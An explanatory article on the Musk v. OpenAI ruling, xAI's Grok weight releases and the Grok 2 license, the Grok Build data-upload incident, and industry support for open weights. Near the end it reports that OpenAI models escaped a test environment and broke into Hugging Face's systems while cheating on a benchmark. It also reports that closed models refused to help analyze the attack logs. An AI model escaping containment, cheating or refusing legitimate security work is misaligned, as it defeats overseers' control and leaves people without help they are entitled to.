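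On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had a charitable duty regarding Musk's donations, or whether such a duty included publishing its models.

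Goldman gives the time limit as three years, which reaches back only to August 2021 from the federal filing. According to The American Bazaar, the finding was that any harm to Musk had come before the deadline. He would have struggled to claim that he learned of the openness problem later, because he had publicly called OpenAI "the opposite of open" in September 2020. His early complaints are the best evidence that he meant what he said about openness, but they are also a reason he should have sued sooner.

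Goldman also quotes her Fortune colleague Jeremy Kahn, who had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point" and that Musk would settle at the last minute. Instead, Musk went to trial, though most legal analysts expected him to lose, and testified under oath about his own companies. That counts against the suit being only a stunt, but it is equally consistent with a sincere grievance and with a determination to damage OpenAI.

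Musk said on X that the court had ruled "just on a calendar technicality". He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. But the jury decided a factual question, when he knew enough to sue, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's factual findings. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

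Musk also had antitrust claims remaining for a possible second phase of the trial. Swift (2026), of the legal news service MLex, thought the testimony had made them harder to prove, since the judge had concluded that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". By early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling on his appeal.

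## What has xAI released since, and on what terms?

Since Grok-1, xAI has published the weights of one more of its main language models, Grok 2. It released them in August 2025, a year after launching the model, under a much stricter license than Grok-1's. Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow by about February 2026, but there were no reports of its release by early December of that year.

| Model | Launched | Weights published | Delay | License |
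|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | Just over four months | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok-1.5 | March 2024 | No | – | – |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 23 August 2025 | About a year | xAI Community License |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | No, though promised | Over 21 months so far | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | – | – |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | No | – | – |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | No | – | – |

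### Musk's rule for old models

When Musk launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said xAI would open-source each version once the next was fully released. He expected Grok 3 to be mature within a few months, and said xAI would then open-source Grok 2.

That month Musk was also bidding for OpenAI's assets and saying that OpenAI should return to being open source. This exposed him to a charge of hypocrisy, because xAI had published no model weights for eleven months and Grok 2 was still closed. In his defense, he had suggested in 2023 that models be open-sourced after a six-month delay, and Grok 2 had only just reached that age. But he set no date for releasing its weights, and the release took another six months.

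Dey (2025), in *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, reported for Reuters that Musk announced the release on Saturday, 23 August, and said Grok 3 would follow in roughly six months. xAI had launched Grok 4 in July, as Open Source For You's *Elon Musk And xAI Open Source Grok 2.5* noted, so Grok 3 was already out of date and Grok 2 was two generations old when outsiders got it. That fits a loose reading of the rule. xAI published Grok-1 before announcing Grok-1.5, which was earlier than the rule would have required. It then skipped Grok-1.5, although one could call that model an update rather than a new version.

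The delay in releasing Grok 3's weights is harder to excuse, because xAI has already moved on from Grok 4. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) dated Grok 4.5's public launch to 9 July 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the next release on 12 August. If Grok 4 was never mature enough to trigger the release of Grok 3, it is hard to see what "mature" could mean. Musk never defined the word, so he can wait as long as he likes without breaking his rule.

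On 8 February 2026, someone on X asked Musk about making Grok 3 openly available, which he had promised to do in six months, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described this as fulfilling his pledge, but he had only repeated it. He made much the same promise under oath at the OpenAI trial that spring, without a date. In July, It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* reported that the six-month window had closed months earlier, with no sign of Grok 3 on Hugging Face, where xAI had posted Grok 2.

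xAI may have delayed publishing Grok 3 partly because the model is closely related to its later ones. xAI's December 2025 data disclosure said that Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast all began training "on or about September 2024" (xAI, 2025). The shared date suggests, though it doesn't prove, that xAI built the Grok 4 models on the same first round of training as Grok 3. If so, publishing Grok 3 in early 2026 would have given rivals much of the groundwork for a newer product. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-1 and Grok-1.5 also share a start date, August 2023, and xAI published Grok-1 anyway. But xAI had less to lose then than in August 2026, when, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), Grok 4.6 scored about level with one of OpenAI's best models on a widely watched index and just behind one of Anthropic's.

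### "Grok 2.5" and Grok 2

Musk called the August 2025 release "Grok 2.5" and said it had been xAI's best model the year before. *Grok 2*, xAI's download page for the same release, describes the files as the weights of Grok 2, "a model trained and used at xAI in 2024".

Grok 2 is easier to use than Grok-1 because xAI published the tuned version, which can hold a conversation once loaded. It is also slightly smaller, with 269.5 billion weights according to xAI. The download is about 500 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per weight. xAI's suggested command for running the model reduces this to one byte and splits the weights across eight processors, with about 34 gigabytes on each. xAI says each processor needs more than 40 gigabytes of memory, about half of what Grok-1's users needed in practice, but running the model still requires a data-center server.

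xAI published the base model of Grok-1 but not of Grok 2, so researchers can't compare Grok 2 before and after tuning. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) also records no published training data, training code or technical paper, and says the model card gives only instructions for use. An archived copy of the download page showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month. No hosting company was offering the model through Hugging Face, although 92 users had asked for one.

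### The license

xAI's download page refers to a "Grok 2 Community License Agreement". xAI (2025) last updated the text on 4 November 2025, under the title "xAI Community License Agreement". The new title could suit later models, but Grok 2 is the only one the text names. The revision probably left the main terms alone, because The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* had already listed the same conditions on commercial use, training and attribution when the model came out.

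The license lets anyone use, copy, modify and distribute Grok 2 for research and other non-commercial purposes. However, the permission is "revocable", unlike the copyright permission in Apache 2.0, and the agreement doesn't specify how or when xAI might revoke it. A business that builds a product on Grok 2 has to accept an uncertainty it wouldn't face with Grok-1.

Companies of any size may use Grok 2 commercially for free, provided that they and their affiliates follow xAI's Acceptable Use Policy. Under three headings, the policy requires users to comply with the law, not to harm people or property, and to respect guardrails and not mislead. Apache 2.0 has no rules about what people use the work for. The Grok 2 license links to the policy on xAI's website without specifying a version, so xAI could apparently change the conditions after a company has downloaded the model.

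The ban on training other models matters most to AI developers. They may tune Grok 2, but they may not use the model, anything derived from it or its outputs to "train, create, or improve" any other general-purpose AI model. The engineer Tim Kellogg, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, was probably referring to this ban when he wrote of "anti-competitive terms". Grok-1, by contrast, was released under Apache 2.0, which lets competitors build new models from it.

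The license also seems to contradict itself on this point. A later clause, on ownership, states that the agreement does not impose "any restrictions or obligations" on the use of outputs, but the training ban is such a restriction. A cautious developer would obey the ban, because a court might decide that it overrides the more general clause, though the court might instead read the ambiguity against xAI, which wrote the text.

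Anyone who distributes Grok 2, or a product containing it, must include the agreement and a copyright notice and prominently display "Powered by xAI". Apache 2.0 also requires people to pass on the license and existing notices, but they don't have to advertise the original developer.

A user who breaks the terms of the Grok 2 license loses it at once and must delete every copy of the model and everything made from it. The license also ends if the user sues anyone claiming that Grok 2 infringes a patent or copyright, unless the suit responds to one the other side filed first. A newspaper that thought xAI had copied its articles into Grok 2 would therefore lose the right to use the model if it sued for copyright infringement. Under Apache 2.0's narrower provision, someone who brings a patent suit over the work loses the patent permissions but keeps the copyright ones.

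The remaining clauses are more ordinary. xAI gives no warranty, limits its liability to $100 and sends disputes to courts in Tarrant County, Texas. It may also transfer the agreement in a merger, which became relevant three months later when SpaceX bought the company.

xAI has released Grok 2's weights, but the license is not open source in the strict sense because it limits what people may do with the model. Grok-1's license had no such limits, so xAI became less open between the two releases, even though the second model was more useful.

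### OpenAI's open weights

On 5 August 2025, eighteen days before xAI released Grok 2's weights, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weights language models since GPT-2. They are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* says the company tuned them with the same techniques as its best closed reasoning models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says they come under Apache 2.0 together with a usage policy. In October OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions tuned to sort content by rules the user writes, also under Apache 2.0.

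xAI published a former flagship model that it no longer relied on, while OpenAI made new models for publication and kept its flagships closed. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI was still withholding the architecture, training data and methods behind its most advanced models, including the forthcoming GPT-5. An outsider would learn more from Grok 2 about how a leading commercial chatbot had worked, but a developer who wanted to build something would prefer OpenAI's terms.

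It isn't clear that either company was responding to the other. Musk had said earlier in August that xAI would open Grok 2. Altman had admitted in January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models, which Fortune linked to the success of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Code without weights

Much of what Musk has opened since 2024 is ordinary program code. In January 2026, xAI released the code that ranks posts in X's "For You" feed, and it updated that code in May. Musk's team had published part of an earlier version in 2023 but, according to It's FOSS, never delivered the promised updates. xAI has also published Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions the chatbot receives before a user's question.

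The new feed-ranking system uses a model based on Grok's design, so the code won't reproduce its results without that model's weights.

In July 2026 xAI released the code of Grok Build, a tool that lets Grok write and edit software on a user's computer. The release came after a researcher found that the tool uploaded a user's entire code repository, including its history, to xAI's cloud storage. In one test, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), the model needed 192 kilobytes of data and the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes, about 27,800 times as much. The tool uploaded the repository even when the user had switched off the setting that shared data to improve the model. Another user, who had run the tool in his home directory, said it had uploaded his password manager's database and his SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

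On 14 July Musk promised to delete all the uploaded data and to open the code after a security audit. xAI published the code the next day under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines and guessed that xAI was trying to win back its users' trust. He also found remnants of the upload feature, apparently disabled. Publishing the code let an outsider check part of what the company said about its product, but nobody outside xAI could use the code to confirm that the company had deleted the files on its servers.

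Users can connect Grok Build to a model on their own machine, but xAI did not include the weights of a current Grok in the release. On the day the tool came out, Musk announced that X's whole codebase would become open source after a security review. He said outside reviewers could confirm that the published code matched the code X runs. It's FOSS quoted a reply from the YouTuber JerryRigEverything: "Don't you say this every few months?"

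### Safety rules for hosted models

xAI's safety framework, which it updated on 30 December 2025 and published alongside the data disclosure, has no policy on releasing weights. It doesn't say which models xAI might publish, what tests they would need to pass or who would decide. The closest it comes is a remark that the benefits of deployment might outweigh the risks for a particular "type of release".

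Most of the safeguards in the framework work only while xAI controls the model. The company says it filters questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons, limits some features to trusted users, and may suspend accounts or shut a system down in an emergency. It can't do any of this to a copy running on someone else's server, and the server's owner can also train the model to stop refusing requests. The Grok 2 license makes users responsible for adding their own filters and human oversight.

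The framework treats leaked or stolen weights as a danger. xAI says it encrypts its weights and monitors for unauthorized transfers, with security meant to stop a determined thief without government backing. These precautions are reasonable for a current model and don't rule out releasing an old one. But a company that planned to release the weights of each generation in turn would need a way to decide when a model was safe to publish, and xAI doesn't provide one in the framework.

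### Musk's support for open weights in 2026

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter in favor of open-weights models. Combs (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*, reported that Musk replied, "This has my full support," but did not sign. His company SpaceX soon signed, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists both SpaceX and OpenAI among the more than 270 signatories as of 3 August. SpaceX's AI arm was also a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July.

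The letter's signatories ask the government to fund computing and shared data for researchers and to avoid premature restrictions on open models, but signing does not commit any company to release an open model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed even though they offer mostly closed models.

The letter is also in tension with xAI's license for Grok 2. It defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as a widely used and legitimate technique, but the license forbids developers to distill Grok 2 into a general-purpose model of their own. SpaceX was asking lawmakers to leave developers free to do something its own license forbids, though the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the letter opposes sweeping government restrictions and a license is a private agreement.

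In November 2026 Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly appealed for Grok to be opened. His company had a practical reason to want more open models. Axios reported that in July some OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that nobody can recall published weights, which matters more as models improve. That objection is serious for a current flagship but weaker for Grok 3, which was well over a year old by November.
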